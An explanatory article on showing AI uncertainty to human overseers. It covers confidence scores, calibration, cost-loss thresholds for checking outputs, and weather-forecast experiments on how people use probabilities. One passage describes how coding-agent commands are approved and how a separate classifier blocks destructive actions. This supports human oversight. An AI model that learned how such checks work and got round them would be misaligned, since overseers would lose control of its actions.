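# Presenting AI Uncertainty to Human Overseers

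## What does a human overseer of AI have to decide?

A human overseer of artificial intelligence (AI) decides whether an AI system's outputs and actions take effect. The overseer can accept what the system produced, reject it, or spend time checking it first. Overseers who judge outputs are reviewers, and those who supervise actions are operators. Nobody can check everything, so many systems signal their uncertainty by giving a percentage, a cautious phrase, a warning, or no answer at all. Research on presenting AI uncertainty looks for the signals that lead overseers to better decisions, which is a separate question from whether people like or trust them.

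Some overseers judge single sentences. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited people online to rate sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. A rater reads the sentence, searches the web and picks a label such as "accurate", "inaccurate" or "disputed". Companies use ratings like these to evaluate and train their models, so if a rater misses a false sentence, the harm can extend well beyond one conversation.

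A software developer who works with an AI coding agent, a program that writes code and runs commands by itself, has to decide whether to approve commands that the agent asks to run midway through a task. A command may delete data or expose a password, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that such effects may leave no trace in the finished code. In their survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

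Other professionals use AI tools that produce risk estimates. For example, a model might estimate that a hospital patient has a 12% chance of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. This probability is the model's output, not a measure of confidence in some other output. The doctor can act on it, set it aside, or order a blood test.

### Where uncertainty signals come from

Coding agents and chatbots run on large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities are the most direct signal of the model's uncertainty. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) turns them into a confidence score by taking the geometric mean over the answer's tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. However, the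 score reflects wording as well as content. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, a problem that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) discuss at length in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Companies that sell the use of a model also often withhold its token probabilities.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples needs no such access. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and calculated the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common rating. If all 50 runs are usable and 31 of them give "accurate", the confidence is 62%. The repeated runs multiply the computing required, and the confidence can be high even when the rating is wrong, because a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it in every run.

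Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes less computation, but the numbers tend to be high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and confidence in the wrong answers also clustered at high values.

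A second model can also judge an agent's actions. Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent has by default sent each action to a separate classifier on most individual and team plans. The classifier blocks actions it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made this the default after a trial in which the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than human testers did.

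No source of confidence is best in every case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among 20 sampled answers with the model's stated confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer. After a statistical correction, stated confidence did better, at least for the one small model they used.

The signal can reach the overseer in several forms, whatever its source. If an answer has a confidence of 70%, the screen can show that number, called a confidence score, or a hedge such as "probably". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) treats hedges as a signal in their own right, because a program can also estimate confidence from a model's cautious phrasing. A prediction set lists several candidate answers, enough to include the correct one in a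 stated share of cases, such as 90%. With abstention, the model gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the case may then pass to a person, which is called referral. A warning shows the answer with a flag on it.

When an AI system shows a confidence score, the overseer has to decide whether a score of, say, 70% is high enough. When the system instead abstains or shows a warning, its designer has already made that decision by choosing the threshold, often without knowing how a mistake would affect the overseer.

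### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is calibration, which means that the stated confidence matches how often the outputs are correct. For example, about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. Formally, if *c* is the score and *Y* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, calibration requires Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the score takes.

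Discrimination is how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Two invented models show how far the properties can diverge. Each produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct.

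| | Score on the 80 correct outputs | Score on the 20 wrong outputs | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | Perfect: 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct | None (0.5) |
| Model B | 99% | 95% | Poor: none of the outputs marked 95% is correct | Perfect (1.0) |

Real systems lean towards one or the other. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes models with strong discrimination and poor calibration, rather like Model B. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence, and it moved towards Model A. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve, because the training mostly moved the scores around among a few high values.

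Model B's fault is easier to fix than Model A's. Anyone with a record of past outputs can replace each score with the share of outputs at that score that were correct, which would turn Model B's 95% into 0%. Xu and colleagues used a method of this kind, isotonic regression, which corrects the scores without reversing their order. Relabelling scores can't fix Model A, because all its outputs have the same score.

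The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). It reflects both properties, and lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade 15 commercial models, since superseded, on 200 four-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a single human volunteer who had web access and a minute per question (0.105).

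Operators also face the problem that an agent's work runs over many steps, and sound scores for single commands do not by themselves give a sound score for the whole job. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time and has a perfectly calibrated score of 50%. Multiplying the scores suggests a 25% chance that the whole task succeeds. But the true chance is 50% if both steps depend on the same piece of luck, and zero if each succeeds only when the other fails.

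### When a check is worth its cost

Even with a perfect uncertainty score, an overseer still has to weigh the resources a check would take against the loss it could prevent. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, states the standard rule from decision theory, which is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

Let *C* be the cost of a check, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *p* the chance that the output is wrong. Suppose for now that a check always finds the error. Accepting the output unchecked then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while checking costs *C* whatever happens. Checking is the better choice when *p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as

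*p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is the cost-loss threshold. If a check takes 5 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 60, the threshold is 5/60, or about an 8.3% chance of error, which corresponds to a confidence of about 91.7%. An output marked 90% confident has a 10% chance of error and an expected loss of 6 minutes, so the reviewer should spend the 5 minutes checking it. An output marked 95% confident has an expected loss of 3 minutes, so the reviewer should accept it without checking.

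All this holds only if the scores are calibrated, as the two models in the table show. Every output from Model A has a 20% chance of error, so the reviewer checks all 100 and spends 500 minutes. Model B's scores, taken at face value, imply error rates of 1% and 5%. Both are under the threshold, so the reviewer accepts every output and loses 1,200 minutes to the 20 errors, at 60 minutes each. Once Model B's scores are corrected, the reviewer checks only the 20 wrong outputs, which takes 100 minutes, compared with 500 for Model A.

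The threshold for reviewing a command depends heavily on the stakes. If a developer can read a command in half a minute and a bad one would take ten hours to repair, reading is worthwhile when the chance that the command is bad exceeds 0.5/600, or one in 1,200. If the scores are accurate, a command marked 99% safe is still worth reading, but one marked 99.95% safe is not. Few systems have the track record to show that their scores are accurate so close to certainty.

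Checks also miss errors. A check that finds only half of all errors saves half as much as one that finds them all, so the threshold for checking doubles to 16.7%. The output marked 90% has a 10% chance of error, so it would now be accepted without a check. A poor check may therefore not be worth making even where errors are fairly common, and the overseer then needs a better check or should not use the system for that task. Rejecting an output unseen makes sense when going without it is better than either checking it or risking the error.

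Sometimes people cannot agree on *L*. Raftery describes how the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee faced this when advising on hunting quotas for the Inuit. Its members saw no prospect of agreeing on how to weigh the loss of a whale against the benefit to the community, so they set a 5% limit on the risk that the whale stock would shrink. An organisation that cannot agree on how to weigh its AI system's mistakes could likewise set a maximum error rate and base its decisions on that limit.

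### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Overseers can rely on an AI too much or too little. Over-reliance is following an AI when it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. Under-reliance is failing to use an AI's output when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour seen in what people accept and reject. Someone may have to use a tool they distrust. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a person who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without ever telling a good output from a bad one.

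One bad outcome is weak evidence of over-reliance. Under the 5-and-60-minute rule, a reviewer should accept outputs marked 95%, and one in twenty of those will be wrong. A fair test covers many cases and counts the time spent on checks. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date of the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

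Much of this work aims for complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. This requires that people be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and that there be a way to identify those cases. Xu and colleagues tested both conditions on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right, and the majority vote of human raters got 49.9%. Using whichever answer had the higher confidence score raised accuracy to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect division of labour could have improved accuracy only to a limited extent. Those items were also hard to identify from the scores, because the AI's confidence was much the same on its right and wrong answers. Jain and colleagues found a clearer gain in fact-checking, where people did better than the AI on cases in which its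 confidence was low.

### Why weather forecasting is the comparison

Weather services faced these questions long before AI developers did. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since 1965, and psychologists have spent decades testing how people use such numbers. Forecasters can check these probabilities each day against whether it rained. Raftery notes that raw probabilities from ensembles (sets of parallel weather simulations) are typically poorly calibrated until statisticians adjust them. In experiments such as those on when to salt icy roads, calibrated probabilities improved people's decisions and raised their trust in the forecast.

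In one weather experiment that Raftery describes, people decided whether to issue an advisory for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they saw the probability of wind above 20 knots, and far more when they saw the probability of wind below 20 knots, even though subtracting either number from 100% gives the other. Designers of AI displays could easily create the same problem, because a confidence score gives the chance that the output is correct, while a reviewer deciding whether to check it needs the chance that it is wrong.

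The main difference is that an overseer often has other evidence, whereas someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella seldom has a forecast of their own. The rater can search the web, the developer knows which files matter, and the doctor can examine the patient. A score of 90% describes all the outputs given that score, so a reviewer who has spotted a wrong date in one of them should put its chance of error far above 10%. A reviewer who knows the subject well and finds no errors may reasonably put it below 10%.

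## Do people decide better when a forecast states its uncertainty?

Much of the evidence that stating uncertainty improves decisions comes from one game, in which the player runs a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each evening the player sees a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decides whether to spread salt. Salting costs money, but if the player skips it and the roads freeze, the penalty is much larger. A reviewer deciding whether to check an AI output faces the same kind of choice, with checking as the equivalent of salting.

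### The original game

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had 51 students at Pennsylvania State University decide whether to salt roads each night for three simulated months of 30 nights. Salting cost 1,000 tokens. The penalty for an untreated freeze depended on how busy the roads would be the next morning, from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday night to 10,000 on a Wednesday. Salting was therefore worth its cost when the probability of freezing was above 50% on a Saturday, but above only 10% on a Wednesday. This variation helped the researchers distinguish players who weighed the risk against the cost from those who followed a fixed rule of thumb. Each student received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left from one randomly chosen month.

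All the students saw the same temperature forecasts. One group knew only that the forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. A second group also saw a standard error for each night and knew that the true temperature had a two-thirds chance of falling within that distance of the forecast. A third group saw the standard error and the probability of freezing.

The researchers scored choices by expected profit, which depends on the odds at the time of the choice and not on the weather that followed. Expected profit averaged 14,180 tokens a month in the first group, 15,590 in the second and 15,840 in the third. The second and third groups also took less risk, with the expected variance of their profits more than a quarter lower. But the students' actual profits hardly differed (14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens), because chance favoured some of the poorer bets. An organisation that judged a new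 display by a few months of results could miss a real improvement in the same way.

Adding the probability of freezing to forecasts that already gave the standard error brought no significant gain. No group saw the probability without the standard error, so the experiment cannot show what effect the probability would have had on its own.

Most of the benefit came in the first month, perhaps partly because players learned as they went. Roulston and colleagues also suggest that the forecast temperature alone was enough to make the right choice on more nights in the later months. A player who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have departed from the best strategy on six nights in the first month, two in the second and three in the third.

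### Probabilities, frequencies and advice

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports three experiments with a simpler version of the game, developed with the psychologist Susan Joslyn. Salting cost $1,000 in game money and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so the cost-loss threshold was one-sixth. Because the game used whole-number percentages, the best strategy was to salt whenever the probability of freezing was at least 17%.

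For Experiment 1, LeClerc recruited 304 psychology students at the University of Washington and kept data from 284. Each student made 120 decisions and learned the actual temperature after each one. One group saw only a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. Two other groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a probability ("20% chance") or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth group saw the temperature and advice on whether to salt. The advice followed the 17% rule without mentioning it, so always taking the advice was the best strategy.

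The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F in half of the trials and 6.5°F in the other half. The table gives results for the 150 people who started with the more accurate half. The shortfall is how much higher the expected cost per night was with their choices than with the best choices. The last two columns cover the nights in the more accurate half that were close to the threshold.

| Forecast shown | Shortfall, small errors | Shortfall, large errors | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Did not salt when it was 17–23% |
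|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and probability | $91 | $355 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

People who saw a probability or a frequency made better decisions than people who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. Probabilities and frequencies worked about equally well. Advice did not significantly improve either decisions or trust.

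Large forecast errors hurt everyone, but they hurt people without a probability or frequency most. To create these errors, LeClerc doubled the spread of the actual temperatures and left the forecast temperatures unchanged. This raised the average chance of freezing from about 25% to 36%. The chance was now at least 26% on every night, so the best policy was to salt every time. People who saw a probability or frequency could see that the risk had risen. On a matched set of nights when salting was right with either error size, they salted 64% of the time with small errors and 72% with large ones. People who saw neither salted less often when errors were large, dropping from 63% to 58%.

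These gains depended on the order of the trials. Among the 134 people who started with the large errors, the four formats produced no significant difference in decisions or trust, even after the forecasts became more accurate. After finding this order effect, LeClerc restricted the main analysis to the other group, and also dropped two of the four simulated months because many players had run out of money by the end. The benefit is therefore less certain than it appears in the table. The order effect also raises the concern that a good confidence display may do little for overseers who have already watched an AI system fail many times.

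### Why the advice did not help

People may have ignored the advice because nobody had explained it. In Experiment 2, which analyzed data from 164 students, LeClerc gave one group the arithmetic behind the 17% rule. Another group read that salt would sometimes be unnecessary but that the advice would pay off in the long run, much as a fair coin approaches half heads over many tosses. Neither explanation improved decisions or trust. The average expected cost per decision was $1,075 with the arithmetic, $1,074 with the long-run account, $1,082 with advice alone and $1,094 with no advice, and these differences were not significant. The advice did reduce errors close to the threshold, where people given advice alone chose wrongly on 35% of nights, compared with 41% for people given no advice.

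In Experiment 3, the mean expected value of a decision among the 170 students analyzed was -$1,034 with advice and a probability, -$1,054 with advice and a frequency, and -$1,121 with a temperature alone. Trust was significantly higher only in the frequency group, although the probability group's decisions improved at least as much.

LeClerc concludes that combining a probability with advice keeps the benefits of both. The experiment can't establish this, because no group saw a probability without advice. The conference abstract *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* reports that adding recommendations to uncertainty estimates brought no improvement, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the estimates.

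An AI system's abstentions and warnings resemble this advice because they also depend on a threshold that someone else chose. The salting results suggest that such signals can have little influence even when they are correct, and that explaining the rule may not fix this if people still cannot see the underlying probability.

### Too many gambles near the threshold

The players' main mistake was leaving roads unsalted when they should have treated them, and showing them the probability of freezing did not correct it. In Experiment 1, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who saw only the temperature. The people who saw the probability still did better overall because they wasted much less salt on safer nights and made better decisions at higher probabilities. Adding advice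 in Experiment 3 did not solve the problem either. People given advice and a probability left the roads untreated 60% of the time, compared with 55% for people given only a temperature.

Many players seem to have set their threshold for salting too high. Among those who saw a probability and described a cut-off, the average cut-off was 31%. At that probability, leaving the road untreated has an expected cost of about $1,860, compared with $1,000 for salting it. Of the 155 people who saw a probability or a frequency, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty, although many answers were too vague to classify.

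Every group in Experiment 3 did worse, in expectation, than someone who ignored the forecasts and salted every night, which costs exactly $1,000 per decision. LeClerc attributes the participants' gambling to a general tendency to take risks when every option involves a loss, and to their experience that most nights did not freeze. The pay scheme may also have contributed. Participants earned a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the balance that salting every night would leave. Salting every night therefore earned no cash, and falling below $24,000 carried no further penalty.

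No experiment tested the obvious remedy of giving players both the nightly probability and the 17% rule. Players in Experiment 2 learned the rule but could not apply it themselves because they never saw the probability, while players in Experiment 3 saw the probability but were not told the rule. A display for AI reviewers could show both, for example "10% chance of error; a check is worthwhile above 8%", if someone has worked out the costs.

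### Why a probability might help

LeClerc offers three explanations for the benefit of stated uncertainty. One is that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so a number lets them apply their own threshold, whereas advice imposes someone else's. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue*, cite a survey that found such differences among emergency managers, who were asked how likely a storm would have to be before they began to prepare. About 30% answered 50%, and about 35% answered 70%, so no single warning threshold could suit both groups. In the salting game, however, everyone faced the same costs and had the same goal, and using any threshold other than 17% could only lower a player's expected score. Differences in risk tolerance may explain why players disregarded the advice, but they do not explain why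 the probability improved decisions.

Another explanation is that people already expect forecasts to be wrong. In Experiment 1, players most often said they would salt at 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they were allowing for error they hadn't been told about. A stated probability replaces this guess with a better one. This would explain the better decisions without appealing to trust, especially in the large-error trials, where the risk was higher at the same forecast temperature.

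The last explanation is that a probability makes a miss look less like a failure. If the forecast is 35°F with a 20% chance of freezing, a frozen road is an outcome the forecaster allowed for. People did trust forecasts with probabilities more, but in Experiment 1 the probabilities did not significantly reduce the loss of trust as errors grew. A later experiment on snow provides better support.

### When the forecast changes

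Forecasters sometimes hesitate to revise a forecast because they fear losing the public's trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) tested this fear in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* with 398 students, who advised schools on whether to close for snow. For each of 130 decisions, students saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts for Wednesday. They lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open if at least six inches fell, so closing was the better choice when the probability of that much snow was above 33%. Half the students saw only the expected depth, while the other half also saw the probability of six inches or more.

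Students made slightly better decisions when the forecast included a probability. Their choices fell short of the best choice by an average of 1.43 points with the probability and 1.47 without it. Average trust was 3.99 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.82 without the probability. Each inch of forecast error also reduced trust a little less when students had seen a probability, which fits the idea that people lose less trust over a wrong forecast if it stated its uncertainty.

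Contrary to the researchers' prediction, trust rose slightly when the two forecasts disagreed. Students also expected a wider range of outcomes and closed schools more often, as if they took the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In their own snowfall estimates, they gave the newer forecast about ten times as much weight as the older one.

The finding on trust may not hold for every kind of revision. Most of the changed forecasts moved upwards, and in 72% of those cases the snowfall exceeded even the second forecast, so the revision was in the right direction. Earlier experiments by the same laboratory, with smaller and more tightly controlled changes, found that inconsistency reduced trust, though less than inaccuracy did. The results still give little reason to keep showing an outdated number. If an AI agent finds new evidence halfway through a task, its operator needs the revised probability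 of failure.

### The wider evidence

The salting and snow experiments belong to a large literature. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) covers 327 relevant studies, found through database searches, earlier reviews and citation chains. Two researchers independently scored each study from 1 to 3 on whether its results would generalise, whether it could establish cause and effect, and how closely it related to weather hazards. Studies of how the public understands and uses probabilities scored well, while studies of verbal expressions generally scored poorly. Experiments on numerical formats established cause and effect well, but their participants rarely represented the US population.

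The journal version of the review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that average people can use probabilities and that probabilities generally improve decisions if presented suitably. The evidence for this is narrower than one would expect from the number 327. Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 studies for their claim that nearly all studies favour probabilities over single-value forecasts. At least eight have Joslyn as an author, and another of the 15 is the original salting experiment. The claim also counts higher trust and better understanding as benefits, so a study could favour probabilities without showing that anyone made better decisions.

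The review separates specific probabilities from general reminders that no forecast is certain. These reminders can undermine trust. Many chatbots display a general reminder that the system can make mistakes, but it doesn't help reviewers choose which answers to check.

### How far the results apply to AI

The probabilities in these experiments were accurate. Roulston and colleagues drew each night's temperature from the distribution described in the forecast. LeClerc matched the frequency of freezing to the stated probabilities, and Burgeno and Joslyn adjusted some of the historical snow probabilities to achieve the same match. In an earlier experiment by Burgeno and Joslyn, the event happened half the time whatever the stated probability, and adding probabilities had no effect. AI confidence scores often fall between these cases in accuracy. A designer who wants the benefit seen in the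 salting game has to calibrate the scores first, on outputs similar to those the overseer will see.

The players also had almost no other information. They could not look at the sky or call a colleague in the next town, so a probability could add to their knowledge without competing with it. A person reviewing an AI's output who knows the subject has to combine the score with other evidence, and may give the score too much or too little weight. One weather study comes closer to this situation. In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues asked people to make their own wind forecasts from historical information. Ripberger and colleagues count it among the 15 favourable studies, but historical wind data are very different from a doctor's examination of a patient.

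Players learned the outcome of each decision within seconds, but a reviewer who accepts a false sentence may never find out, and a developer may discover a harmful command weeks later. Without feedback, overseers cannot easily learn whether to trust a score of 90%. Feedback can also mislead. In the salting game, a run of mild nights may have made gambling look safe. An operator who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has had a similar run.

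The game was also simpler than oversight because the instructions gave the exact cost of salt and of a freeze, and salt always worked. Overseers seldom have either advantage, so they need more than a display of the right probability to decide well.

The reliance on students looks less serious given the results of two other games. In *The Met Office Weather Game*, Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2019) compared forecast formats using an online game about selling ice cream, which more than 8,000 people played. Players who saw a probability of rain scored better on average than those who did not. Mylne (2023), in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for the UK's Met Office, describes a flood-control game played at a geoscience conference. Participants earned more when they saw the uncertainty in the river forecasts. Without it they were too cautious and wasted money on protection,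 the opposite of the students' error in the road task. Whether people are too cautious or not cautious enough therefore seems to depend on the task or the people, so a designer cannot assume that AI overseers will check too rarely.

All these experiments also assume that someone can reliably quantify the risk. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, by Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, reviewed 413 experiments and found that few dealt with deep uncertainty, where probability theory gives little guidance. An AI agent doing an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar system may face this kind of uncertainty, with no record of similar cases from which to calculate a probability.

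## What do people think a percentage refers to?

Students in the road-salting game knew what their percentage meant, because it could only be the chance that their town's roads would freeze that night. Everyday forecasts are less clear. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" is a share of some set of cases, but forecasters rarely say which set. That set is called the percentage's reference class, and people who assume different classes can take the same number to mean quite different things.

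In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens which of three things that forecast means: rain for 30% of the time, rain in 30% of the region, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists intend the third. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people did in each European city. Europeans most often chose "30% of the time", and most often picked the correct answer as the least appropriate of the three.

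People who choose time or region believe that it will definitely rain, and are unsure only about when or where. The correct reading implies that it will probably stay dry. When people answered in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin pictured 100 clouds, 30 of them black.

The correct reading was not generally more common in countries where people had seen percentage forecasts of rain for longer. New Yorkers had seen them since 1965 and Amsterdammers since 1975, while the Greek mass media did not carry them at all. People who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the correct reading (a correlation of 0.2). Forecasters may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website gave the region reading, explaining a 10–30% chance as rain "almost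 nowhere" and a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places".

### The event and the class

An earlier, smaller American survey, *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), found a different mistake among 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Hardly any chose the time or region readings, but 56% thought that the forecast gave the chance of rain *somewhere* in the area. Only 39% correctly chose the chance of rain at any one point, such as their own house. The two can differ greatly on a day of scattered showers, when rain somewhere in a large county may be almost certain even if each house has only a 30% chance of rain.

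Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understood the probability but misunderstood which event it referred to. Given a list of possible meanings, 90% picked the right one for the "80%" in a forecast. Replacing the number with words did not help. Only 28% took "precipitation is likely today" to refer to a single point, which was not significantly different from the 39% who read the percentage that way.

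Gigerenzer and colleagues agreed that people can handle the number itself, but they attributed the confusion to the missing reference class. This reflects an old disagreement about what a probability is. Murphy had earlier described a 30% forecast as a bet in which the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. This bet concerns a single day and needs no class of days. However, nobody can tell from one day whether 30% was a good forecast. Weather services judge their forecasts over many days, so checking whether to believe the number requires a reference class.

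A full explanation of a percentage needs to define both the event and the class of occasions it refers to. The National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* defines the event as at least a hundredth of an inch of rain, at any given point in the forecast area, within a stated period. The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* defines the class as all the occasions when the forecast is 20%, on about 20% of which it should rain.

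Later surveys differ on how common the confusion is. *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Of these, 23% correctly took a chance of rain to mean the percentage of days with such a forecast on which it rains, while 47% took it to mean the percentage of the region where it will rain. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% chose the correct interpretation and 21% chose the region.

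*Not as gloomy as we thought* (2019) attributes part of the apparent misunderstanding to the wording of the surveys. In its first study, 92 Americans rated the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow", as harder to understand and imagine than any of the wrong answers, so some people may have rejected it because it sounded odd. The second study replaced it with rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", which refers to the simulations behind the forecast. Among those who chose one of the listed meanings, 67% picked the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the old wording. On a separate question, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all.

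The new wording may make people's understanding look slightly better than it is. In a pilot test, 29% of participants thought it referred to a share of forecasters, so some of the 67% may have chosen the right answer for the wrong reason. The 73% is more convincing because it comes from a direct question about whether rain was certain. Even so, about a quarter of a fairly well-educated online sample thought a 30% chance meant that rain was certain.

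### When a misreading changes a decision

How people interpret the number matters little if they act the same way regardless, and the five-city survey suggests that they sometimes do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 55.9% among those who chose the days reading, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. The time and region readings both treat rain as certain, but the people who chose them had only slightly lower thresholds on average.

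The errand may explain why, since both misreadings give roughly the right chance of getting wet on a short trip. If rain will fall for 30% of the day, someone who steps outside at a random moment has a 30% chance of finding rain. If rain will fall on 30% of the region, a person at a random spot also has a 30% chance of getting wet. An hour outside is long enough to raise the chance somewhat. The answers were also about an imaginary errand, and people may not know their own thresholds very well.

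Misreadings should matter more when any rain would do the damage. Suppose a farmer can delay a harvest at a cost of $1,000, and rain at any time tomorrow would ruin $3,000 of crops. With a 20% chance of rain, harvesting tomorrow has an expected loss of $600, so the farmer should go ahead. A farmer who thinks it will rain for 20% of the day expects to lose the full $3,000 and pays for the delay.

There is some evidence that misreadings make people more cautious. In *Probability of Precipitation*, Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009) asked students how much of the time and over how much of the area it would rain. The correct answer to both questions was that they could not tell from the forecast. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, only 43% got both right in the first experiment, and those who answered incorrectly were more likely to say they would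 wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella. The researchers did not assign students a reading of the forecast, so it may be that cautious people are more inclined to expect rain.

A misreading could also damage trust. Fleischhut and colleagues point out that someone who expects rain in 30% of the region will count a completely dry day as a false alarm, although a dry day is the most likely outcome of a 30% forecast. Their survey did not test whether people lose trust in this way.

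### What "85% confident" means to chatbot users

An AI confidence score is even easier to misread, because an answer can be partly right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs in which a chatbot answered a medical question and gave its confidence as a label or a percentage. The interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but disagreed on what confidence meant. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

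The table sets out four of their readings, with what each would imply for a reviewer.

| Reading of "85% confident" | What it implies about errors | What the reviewer might do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | There is a 15% chance that it is wrong | Check it if a 15% risk is too high |
| 85% of the answer is right | Something in it is certainly wrong | Look for the wrong part |
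| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The source itself may be wrong | Judge the source |
| The AI has already checked the answer | Errors are unlikely | Skip the check |

The second reading resembles "rain for 30% of the time", because people who hold it treat a possible error as certain. The last reading is probably the most dangerous, because a chatbot can produce a high score without checking anything. One interviewee said that if the chatbot was very confident, it must have double-checked the answer, so she would not need to.

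Even people who choose the first reading can disagree about what counts as "the answer". If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A display could truthfully show 98% or 82%, depending on whether the number refers to a claim or to the whole answer. If each claim had only an 85% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right would be about 20%.

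Claims in real answers, like the steps of an agent's task, are rarely independent. The chance that all ten of the 98% claims are right could therefore be from 80% (if no two errors occur together) to 98% (if the claims are always all right or all wrong).

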